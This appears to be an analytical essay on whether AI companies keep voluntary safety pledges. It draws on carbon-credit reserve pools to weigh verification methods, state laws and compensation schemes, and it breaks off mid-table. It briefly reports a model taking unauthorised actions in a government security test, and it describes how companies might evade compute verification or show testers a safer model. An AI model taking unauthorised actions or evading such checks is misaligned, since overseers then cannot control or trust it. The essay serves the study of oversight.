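That August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that one of the company's models had taken unauthorised actions in a British government security test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the two companies' pauses a good first step but said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable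 pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

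A delay, like a forest credit, has to be measured against a baseline. If Anthropic would have started training on 1 December but now starts in mid-January, the delay is about six weeks. If a chip shortage would have held up the run until the new year anyway, only about two of those weeks are additional. Outsiders have not seen the original schedule, and they need a way to measure compute to confirm that the chips stood idle or did other work.

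OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only afterward, so nobody could have checked it as it happened. The November announcement is easier to check because it gives a date. If Anthropic starts pretraining before January, it will have broken a compute pledge, although outsiders might not find out.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check whether AI companies keep their promises. It covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from sixteen companies in 2023 and 2024, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. The paper divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores every company on each.

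Two researchers scored each indicator independently, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed about a year after the first companies.

Securing model weights had the lowest average score, at 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, which cannot be right. No company received full marks, so even if the other five had each met two of the three indicators, the average would have been only 21 percent.

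Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, so a zero does not mean that a company left its weights unprotected. For most of the commitments, the companies had never promised to publish evidence. Some also had a good reason not to, because describing their defences could help thieves.

Suppose companies that protect their weights publish evidence of it with probability d, and the others publish nothing. Five companies published some evidence, so the best estimate of the number protecting their weights is 5/d. That is five companies if d is 1, ten if d is one half, and all sixteen if d is just under a third. The scores contain no information about d, so they cannot show which estimate is right.

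High scores can also be misleading. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because half of the companies did not make models that generate audio or images and so had nothing to mark. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

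OpenAI received the point for advancing AI safety research, although Kahn had reported seven months before the cut-off date that the company was denying compute to its main long-term safety team. The method excluded press reports and leaks. This treated the companies consistently, but it also meant that a company could break a promise without losing points if its own publications looked good.

The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments limited them to models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models trailed the leading ones might have no obligations. The signatories also intended to follow the commitments only until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Nobody set up a process to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and require companies to publish it, for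 instance in a report six months after signing.

### Whether the companies had a choice

The best defence of the companies is that a pause by one of them may achieve little. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose each of two companies values the extra safety at 6 if both pause and at 1 if only one does. Each loses 2 in business if both pause, but a company that pauses alone loses 10, of which its rival gains 8.

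| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 6 − 2 = 4 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Company continues | 1 + 8 = 9 | 0 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if both paused. On these numbers, a company that makes a unilateral pledge promises to give up 10 for a safety benefit of 1. The AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days suggests that a short delay by one company does indeed have only a small benefit.

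This is a good argument against relying on unilateral pledges, but a weaker excuse for dropping one, because Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The numbers also leave out Anthropic's influence on other developers, who adopted similar frameworks after it published its policy. Williams and Freund worry that these developers may now back away from their commitments too.

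Another defence is that a company does not breach a policy by revising it openly under rules that always allowed revision. This is correct as a matter of wording. Williams and Freund also argue that it is better to admit to real constraints than to leave in place a promise nobody intends to keep. Employees, governments and customers at least learn from an open revision that they can no longer rely on the old promise.

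Disclosing a loss does not make up for it. Under PACM, a forest owner who reports logging must still replace the credits, and reporting only avoids the larger penalty for failing to report. Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with more public information about its risks. That information may help others respond, but it does not stop the company from training a dangerous model.

In carbon markets, a reversal is avoidable if the operator can influence its cause. Most of the lapses described here meet that test. OpenAI's executives decided how to allocate its chips, xAI decided to release its coding model, and Anthropic decided to rewrite its policy. Competition influenced these decisions, just as timber prices influence a forest owner's decision to log, but logging still counts as an avoidable reversal.

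The security problem Anthropic described comes closest to being an unavoidable cause. If no company can yet protect its weights against the most capable governments, failing to do so is not neglect. But the old policy required Anthropic to stop in that situation until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic could still have stopped, at a high cost to its business.

Competitive pressure also differs from lightning because it comes from other companies that have made similar promises. When one of them weakens its pledge, the others have more reason to weaken theirs.

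## What outsiders can check about compute and deployment

A company has less reason to weaken its safety pledge if it can confirm that its rivals are keeping theirs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about governments, which may refuse to limit their AI development if they can't check on each other. To check a company's pledge, an outsider needs a quantity to measure, a baseline to compare it with, and access to the records.

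| Commitment | Quantity | Baseline | Who holds the records | How long a lapse could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute for safety research | Computing work done on safety projects | The company's total compute, as the pledge defines it | The company and any cloud providers it rents from | Until the pledge ends, or indefinitely |
| Delay or cap on training | Start date of the run, or operations used in it | The original schedule, or the cap | The company and any cloud providers it rents from | Until the company releases the model, often months later |
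| Limits on public release | Who has access to the model | The promised terms | The company and its customers | Hours to weeks |
| Limits on internal use | Copies running inside the company, and their tasks | The promised terms | The company alone | Indefinitely |

The last column gives rough estimates, assuming that no auditor has access and nobody inside the company talks.

### Measuring a share of compute

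Computing work is easy to define. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could use to work out how much each customer has used:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a job. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent utilisation for a day, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. AI companies need most of these figures to run their data centres, where software assigns jobs to chips and records which team ran each job. An auditor with access to those records could add up the hours without any new technology. Deciding which hours to count in the safety share and which to count in the total is harder.

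The total could mean the capacity a company has at one moment or the work its chips do over a period. Suppose a company owns 100,000 identical chips and reserves 20,000 for safety research, which is 20 percent of its capacity. If the safety team runs many small experiments at 30 percent utilisation while everyone else achieves 60 percent, the team does 11 percent of the work. If its chips were also older and a third as fast as the others, its share would fall to 4 percent.

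The total also depends on which activities the company includes. A company that uses 60 percent of its compute to serve customers and 40 percent for research might promise a fifth of its research compute to safety, which is 8 percent of its total compute. Rented chips make the total harder to check, because each cloud provider has records only of its own chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that providers would need to share information to catch customers who exceed a limit by splitting their work between them. A company that has pledged a share of its compute has a different reason to leave chips out of the count, since a smaller total makes the same amount of safety work look like a larger share.

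Deciding what counts as safety research is harder still. Job records show who ran a program and for how long, but not why. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell. Suppose a company uses 2 percent of its compute to study how to control future models, 6 percent to test models before release, and 12 percent to monitor models and train them to refuse. Depending on the definition, it could truthfully report 2, 8 or 20 percent of its compute as safety research.

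A company and its auditor could reduce disputes over what counts by agreeing on a list of qualifying projects before the year starts. The auditor could then pick computing jobs at random and interview the researchers who ran them. The company and its auditor would also need figures from before the pledge to show that the work was additional. With annual targets, a yearly audit could reveal a shortfall soon after the year ended. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge had no interim targets for an auditor to test.

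### Chips, power and satellite images

A pledge to limit training is easier to define, since it can specify a date for a delay or a number of operations for a cap. But it is harder to check, because the auditor has to show that no prohibited training run happened on any of the chips that could have carried it out.

The auditor could start with an inventory of chips. New chips are traceable because a few companies dominate the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch has identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the chips, in a project that looked only for large sites.

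An inventory of chips sets an upper limit on how much computation a company could have done. California's AI safety law applies to a model above 10²⁶ operations. A company with 100,000 chips like the one in the earlier example could perform that many in 29 days, while a company with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. An inventory could therefore rule out a run of that size by the smaller company, but it could not show whether the larger one had paused for six weeks.

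Satellite images can confirm that a data centre exists and is growing. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to detect because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats the images as independent evidence of construction and operation, which is useful when companies publish little. But the images can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions.

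Electricity use provides a little more information, because large training runs draw high power steadily for weeks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and financial modelling can produce similar readings, and it found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Monitoring is even less informative when a company pauses one run and uses the chips for other work. For example, Anthropic's data centres could draw as much power as before during its current delay without the company breaking its commitment, because the delay does not cover smaller-scale research.

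Usage logs give more direct evidence because they record individual jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a regulatory threshold. The provider would not need to see the customer's data or code. This works best when the provider has no stake in whether the customer keeps its promise. A company that trains models in its own data centre keeps its own logs, so an auditor needs some way to tell whether they are complete.

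### Shavit's plan to inspect the chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed making the chips themselves record evidence. The title refers to a language model from DeepMind, and much of the later work builds on the paper. The plan has three parts:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory. It also stores a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the copy.
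2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. An inspector tests whether that transcript would have produced the weights behind the fingerprint, without repeating the whole run or seeing the company's secrets.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that a company cannot train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

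Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the fingerprints. They need only one chip from a forbidden run to detect it, so the sample can be small if the run used many chips.

Suppose a rule caps training at 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company with 100,000 H100 chips carries on to twice that amount. Only fingerprints from the second half are incriminating, because the company could have stopped at the cap. If the second half takes a year, it occupies about 4,000 chips, or 4 percent of the total. Each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, which gives it a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.8 percent chance of holding evidence, and the chance that n inspections all miss is

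(1 − 0.038)ⁿ

Sixty inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching the company. For the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would need more than 24,000 visits, because that run would occupy only about ten chips for a year.

The same fingerprints could help check a promised delay by showing that a large run was under way before the promised date. But Shavit presented only a design, and it has unsolved problems. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The built-in software also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found a way to do this.

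### Later proposals and the first prototypes

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares a wider range of methods. In one, called compute accounting, a data centre registers everything its chips do, and a verifier repeats some of the registered jobs on a computer that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm 90 percent of them, the other 7.2 million could still run 10,000 chips for the full 30 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the run that the promise forbids.

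Scher and Thiergart also favour limits on the connections between chips. In a large training run, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a chip serving customers sends and receives relatively little text. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together, so a company could prove that it had paused large training runs without shutting down its business. The limits would be weaker evidence of a pause in reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused in August 2026, because models spend much of that stage generating answers, as they do for customers.

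Scher and Thiergart describe methods that mostly needed years of research, but argue that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if a company or government let them in. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) sounds more optimistic because it finds that verifying many agreements appears possible without speculative technology. It also expects some agreements to require major investment in new infrastructure, which brings it closer to Scher and Thiergart's view.

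Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into four checks: that declared work ran as described, that the models, data and code comply with the rules, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has hidden chips. A cheater will target the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation at a declared site but a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the cheater will use a hidden site, and the whole system has about a 20 percent chance of catching them.

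Their answer is to build six separate sources of evidence, so that one can fail without disabling the rest:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices called network taps, which record the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined violators could get around the three technical sources until researchers solve a long list of problems. The three sources that rely on people need less preparation, but it is uncertain how well they would work.

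Work in 2026 has focused on making the technical sources practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which would prevent the operator from changing its account later. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at this outside connection would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building is harder.

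MIRI, an American institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has tested slow connections on AI chips. Its *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that limited bandwidth separated training from customer use in these experiments, and that Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, has made a prototype that limits bandwidth for a small tray of chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how taps, random sampling and repeated computation could be combined in a complete system.

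| Method | Stage reached by late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power readings, cloud usage records | Available now | Cannot establish the purpose of the work |
| Physical inspection and staff interviews | Available now, with precedents in arms control | Need consent or legal authority |
| Chips that prove their identity and what code they run | Available now | Not secure enough against the most capable attackers |
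| Bandwidth limits | Experiments and a small prototype | Not yet shown across a whole data centre |
| Network taps for verification | Designs and cost estimates | Hard to extend to traffic inside the data centre |
| Weight fingerprints with training transcripts | Proposed | Need changes to chip software and better tests for false transcripts |
| Complete systems that combine these methods | Proposed | Nobody has tested one against a determined opponent |

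Hidden chips remain the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known data centres than on finding unknown ones. As developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, they can use smaller sites, which are harder to find, so detection fails before the other controls do. For now, hidden chips are a bigger problem for a treaty between rival states than for a pledge by a leading American company, whose largest models need sites that analysts can find.

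All these systems are meant to establish which program ran on which chips. They would make a company's compute records more trustworthy, but a person would still have to decide whether a program was safety research.

### Public release and internal use

Outsiders usually notice quickly when a company releases a model to the public. Customers can use it, researchers can test it, and the release date is known. Critics could therefore compare xAI's coding model with the company's own limit on lying. But Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and give them a safer version, and that testers can learn little from the answers about how the company trained the model.

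A promise to release a model only to vetted customers is harder to check, because the company holds the customer list. An outsider who obtains access without vetting has found a breach, but repeated refusals of access don't prove that the company vetted its other customers. If the company publishes the weights, the breach is obvious and permanent. Shavit points out that anyone can then copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware.

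Customers don't see how a company uses a model internally. Suppose a company promises not to use a new model for its own research until outside experts have tested it. Its engineers could break the promise immediately, and the only evidence would be in the company's access records. If the company released the model after the tests, outsiders would see nothing inconsistent with the promise.

Researchers have paid less attention to verifying deployment than to verifying training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised deployment to future work. Baker and colleagues do cover deployment, but mainly when it uses thousands of chips for months. A research team might need far fewer chips, and their power use could fall within a sensor's margin of error. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running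 copy of a model. They suggest keeping the weights inside a particular data centre and watching it closely.

Some of the necessary technology exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Onni Aarne, describes chips that can prove to a third party that they are genuine and have current security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, can verify what code is running inside a protected part of the chip. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists checks that verification tools could support, including whether the model a company uses for its own research is one that passed agreed tests. Such a tool would cover only the chips it was installed on, so a company could pass the check on those chips and use an untested model on others.

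### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois now regulate the largest AI developers under similar laws. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The table uses the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

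| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from January 2028 |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and justify major changes to the framework | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
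| Report serious safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws requires a company to report how much compute it gives to safety research or when it starts a training run, so a company that broke a voluntary pledge on either would usually have no duty to tell anyone. The exception is a pledge in the company's legal framework, because all three laws require companies to follow their own frameworks. This gives companies a reason to leave specific promises out of their frameworks. Anthropic's detailed scaling policy, for instance, is not part of its legal framework.

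The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If a company claimed to be keeping a compute pledge that it had abandoned, a state attorney general might be able to sue. But the prohibition exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any plausible reading of a vague pledge. The attorney general would also first have to suspect that the claim was false.

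Deployment rules are stronger for public release than for internal use. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. The report must include any general restrictions on the model's use, and large developers must also summarise their risk assessments. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so using it inside the company does not trigger this report. The quarterly summaries cover risks from internal use, but they go to a state office and are exempt from public records laws. A state official might therefore learn of a lapse that the public could not see, but only if the company's summary described it.

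Illinois goes furthest because someone other than the company will do the checking. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California considered a similar rule. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a draft with yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The law California enacted does not include these audits.

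An Illinois auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as forest owners do under PACM, but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

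These audits could expose a company that ignored its own framework, including any rule in it about internal use, but they would not have to cover a compute pledge that appeared only in a blog post. They are also slow. If an auditor reviewed all of 2028 and finished in March 2029, the public might not learn of a January 2028 breach until April 2029, 15 months later.

The penalties are small compared with what a company could gain. Baker and colleagues describe the largest AI projects as billion-dollar efforts, so a $1 million fine would probably not deter a company from starting a training run early, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine.

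### Employees as a source of detection

Employees can report things that instruments cannot measure, such as whether a project was really safety research. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but warn that their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person who knows about a lapse has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If only three know, it is 14 percent. Many people could report that a safety team never received its chips, while a few engineers could use a restricted model without many colleagues knowing. In practice, the chances are not independent, because the same fear of losing a job or company shares can keep everyone quiet.

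California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who assigns chips to teams might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects such employees when they report violations. Breaking a voluntary pledge often doesn't break the law, so to be protected, even a safety researcher might have to show that the lapse created a specific and substantial danger to the public.

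The new protections cover an employee's reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and Illinois adds its emergency management agency. They do not mention journalists such as Kahn, whose anonymous sources revealed how little compute OpenAI's safety team received.

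## Whether a reserve and periodic checks could cover AI commitments

After the fire at Klamath East, California could count the credits that were no longer backed by stored carbon and cancel others in their place. An auditor who found that an AI company had broken a safety pledge would also need a remedy, and one option is a reserve like those used in carbon markets.

This is an argument from analogy. A buffer pool can make reversible storage dependable under six conditions, so a similar scheme might make AI commitments dependable if they meet the same conditions. The argument has six premises:

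1. Outsiders can measure lapses in a common unit.
2. A reserve can make good a lapse.
3. Companies' lapses are not strongly correlated.
4. Companies do not choose most of their lapses.
5. Somebody notices each lapse.
6. Somebody can enforce the remedy.

The premises need not hold perfectly, because forests fall short on several of them too. Whether a reserve and periodic checks could cover an AI commitment depends largely on what the company has promised. Some commitments are to provide a quantity, such as a share of the company's compute, while others rule out an action, such as releasing a dangerous model.

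Many promises in companies' safety frameworks are what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will delay the model until the matching safeguards are ready. Under Amazon's framework, for example, a model that meets the company's danger thresholds may not be released to the public without appropriate safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

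### Measuring a broken promise

Compute is already measured in operations. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes that a government issue allowances, measured in operations, that AI companies could buy, sell or save for later years. The proposal aims to reward efficient companies, but it also shows that compute could be traded much as carbon is.

The objection is that operations measure the input to safety research, not its output. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. It measures safety knowledge by how much that knowledge reduces the monthly chance of catastrophe. That is the right unit in theory, but no auditor can determine it by examining a research project.

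A forest credit has a similar weakness, since surveyors can measure the carbon in the trees but not how much of it the project added. An auditor could check that a company had supplied the promised compute without knowing how much it had improved safety. Buyers of forest credits accept this weakness, which led to the results described earlier.

The auditor would still have to decide which work counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a way to avoid most of these decisions. The government would require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety research and to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to build better products would be paying for work its rivals could also use. The auditor would mainly check that the company had published the work.

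Publication could make the research less relevant, because companies might keep their most advanced code out of the experiments. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent, adjust the rules, and later raise the share to perhaps 25 percent.

Promises about release have no comparable unit, though the best candidate is risk. Under another AI Futures Project proposal, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a limit such as 1 percent a month. If the estimates were accurate, a regulator could add up and compare the risks from different companies. But the AI Futures Project calls such assessments subjective, and assessors have no past catastrophes of this kind to test their estimates against.

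### A reserve of 40 units

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for the year and pledges 200 of them to safety research. It also places 40 units under the control of an outside trustee as a reserve. At the end of the year, an auditor finds that the safety teams received only 20 units. The trustee's 40 units cover about 22 percent of the 180-unit shortfall, which brings safety research to 60 units.

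The reserve equalled 20 percent of the pledge, which is not small by the standards of carbon markets. The forests in the earlier example contributed 16 percent of their credits. Their pool worked because most of the forests survived, so their contributions could cover the losses from the few that burned. A company that insures only itself needs a reserve of 180 units to cover a shortfall of 180. That is almost the whole pledge, so the company could have delivered the pledge instead.

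The 40 units also arrive late. In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more because it protects against more of the danger ahead. The main scenario covers 18 months, during which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over those months. Research done steadily through the first year has an average of 12 months of danger ahead of it. If the audit takes three months, the reserve arrives in month 15, with three months left. The 40 late units are then worth about as much as 10 delivered on time, or 6 percent of the shortfall.

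That calculation probably overstates the harm from delay, since three-quarters of the risk in Gan's scenario comes in the second half of the growth in capability. But the company might by then have released the model that the research was supposed to make safer.

A fixed reserve also shrinks relative to a growing company. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to company figures that Gan cites. If the company in the example quadrupled its compute in a year, the reserve would fall from 4 percent of its compute to 1 percent. The trustee could avoid this by holding a share of the company's capacity instead of a fixed amount.

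More frequent checks would help more. Suppose the 200 units fall due in four quarterly instalments of 50, and the company delivers 5 in the first quarter. The same reserve covers 89 percent of the 45-unit shortfall. The company must then refill the reserve before the next instalment. If it refuses, the trustee has nothing left for the second quarter, but outsiders learn of the breach nine months sooner than they would from an annual audit.

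The trustee could lend the compute to outside researchers, who could study general questions such as how to detect deception in AI models. They could not test the company's unreleased model unless the company gave them access. A reserve of compute can therefore replace some kinds of safety research but not others.

The company kept 180 units that it had promised to safety research and gave up the 40 in the reserve, so it still gained 140 units. Releasing the reserve also doesn't necessarily slow the development of more powerful models. Gan points out that extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research, and that taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. A company that could choose would probably take the 40 units from whichever use it valued least.

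### Why restraint elsewhere does not undo a release

Emissions from everywhere mix in the atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon stored in Maine can make up for a tonne lost in Oregon. The risks from dangerous AI models do not offset each other this way, because someone who wants help building a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If one company releases such a model, it is just as useful to an attacker even if another company withholds its own.

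Suppose company A releases a model that creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the following year, while company B has kept its promises and adds no risk. If B delayed its next model or doubled its safety research, the total risk would still be 10 percent, because B has no risk of its own to remove.

Now suppose B's model carries a 4 percent risk, which B cuts to 1 percent to compensate for A. If this risk is independent of A's 10 percent risk, the total is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or 10.9 percent. Without B's cut it would have been 13.6 percent, and before A's release it was 4 percent. B's cut may not count as additional, however, because B probably should have made it whatever A did.

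A better reply is that defences can directly reduce the harm from A's model. If the model is good at finding security flaws, money from a reserve could pay programmers to fix those flaws before attackers use them. If A runs the model on its own servers, it can also withdraw the model and stop new misuse, but nobody can recall published weights. Neither remedy restores the earlier situation, because attackers may already have acted.

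For these reasons, proposals on the most dangerous models aim to prevent their release rather than compensate for the harm afterward. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have the power to prevent or discourage releases that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to judge risk in advance because a single failure could be irreversible.

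A promise to delay training falls in between. A company that starts a run six weeks early could later pause for six weeks, which would restore some of the lost time. The pause would be worth less if rivals had sped up their own work in response to the early start.

### When several companies lapse together

A shared reserve could solve the problem of a company insuring only itself. Suppose five companies each pledge 200 units and place 40 in a pool, which then holds 200. If one company lapses and delivers only 20, the pool could cover the missing 180.

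| Companies that lapse | Total shortfall | Share the pool covers | Contribution each company would need for full cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 100% | 36 |
| 2 | 360 | 56% | 72 |
| 3 | 540 | 37% | 108 |
| 5 | 900 | 22% | 180 |

If all five lapse, the pool covers the same 22 percent as the single company's reserve. Five companies also make a small pool. If each has a 20 percent chance of lapsing and the lapses are independent, two or more will lapse about 26 percent of the time. A forest scheme can enrol more members, but only a few companies build the most powerful models.

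Companies are likely to lapse together. Each has more reason to weaken its pledge when a rival does, and some safety frameworks explicitly allow this. Their pledges can also start to apply at about the same time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

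A pool could set its contributions accordingly, as a forest scheme can prepare for a regional drought. The table shows that to cover a lapse by all five members, the pool needs 180 units from each, nine-tenths of the pledge. The pool would then be sound, but it would save the companies almost nothing compared with delivering the compute in the first place.

Companies can also influence each other for the better. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed pauses in training in August 2026. A scheme that helped companies see that their rivals were keeping their promises could strengthen that effect, but two pauses are little evidence of how companies would behave under heavier commercial pressure.

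### Promises that companies choose to break

Most of the recorded lapses were deliberate, so a reserve pool would face the same moral hazard as a forest scheme whose members want to log. Insurers usually exclude losses that policyholders cause deliberately.

Trout (2025) gives the best reply in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Insurers can make customers more careful despite moral hazard by inspecting them, charging riskier customers more, making them pay part of any loss, and refusing claims after gross negligence. Trout expects this to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, where ordinary market pressure is weak. A company that could never pay for the full damage has too little reason to prevent it, and an insurer with money at stake may give it more reason.

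The reply is stronger for accidents than for broken promises. An insurer can require a company to test its models and then pay if a tested model still causes harm. It would have little reason to insure a company against the company's own decision to move chips from safety research to a new product. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the research, concludes that a suitable insurer is unlikely to appear unless the government makes cover mandatory.

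A pooled reserve for AI commitments would therefore have to make any company that broke its commitment replace what was withdrawn, as PACM does for avoidable reversals. This would protect the other members only if someone noticed the breach and could enforce the replacement.

### Records and enforcement

Companies do not yet keep the records that a compute pledge would require. Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, but Gan reports that the figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. In a filing for investors, the company described its compute as one "fungible pool" that it does not assess by individual workload.

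A company could close these gaps in its records by labelling each job when it starts, but it has little reason to do so without an obligation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, provides for independent auditors to assess the companies' controls over their models. It sets no amount of compute for safety research, so it gives the auditors no quantity to check.

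Enforcement depends partly on who has the right to complain. A company's pledge in a blog post gives the public nothing comparable to the certificate a carbon buyer owns. The UNFCCC's panel would require any insurance policy that replaced a project's pool contributions to name the UN secretariat as a beneficiary, and the insurer to be licensed and regulated. An AI pledge could likewise name a beneficiary, such as a research charity entitled to the promised compute.

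The company could still refuse to pay and fight the claim for years. Collateral avoids much of this problem because the company hands it over before anyone knows whether it will keep the promise. The trustee then needs only the authority to keep or release the collateral.

### Five designs compared

Each of the following designs keeps part of the carbon model. Most are adaptations, because published proposals for AI mainly address accidents, regulation or promises between governments.

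| Design | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it restores | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held by a third party | A cloud provider or trustee | An audited shortfall | Some safety research, late | Too little compute, or a holder that depends on the company |
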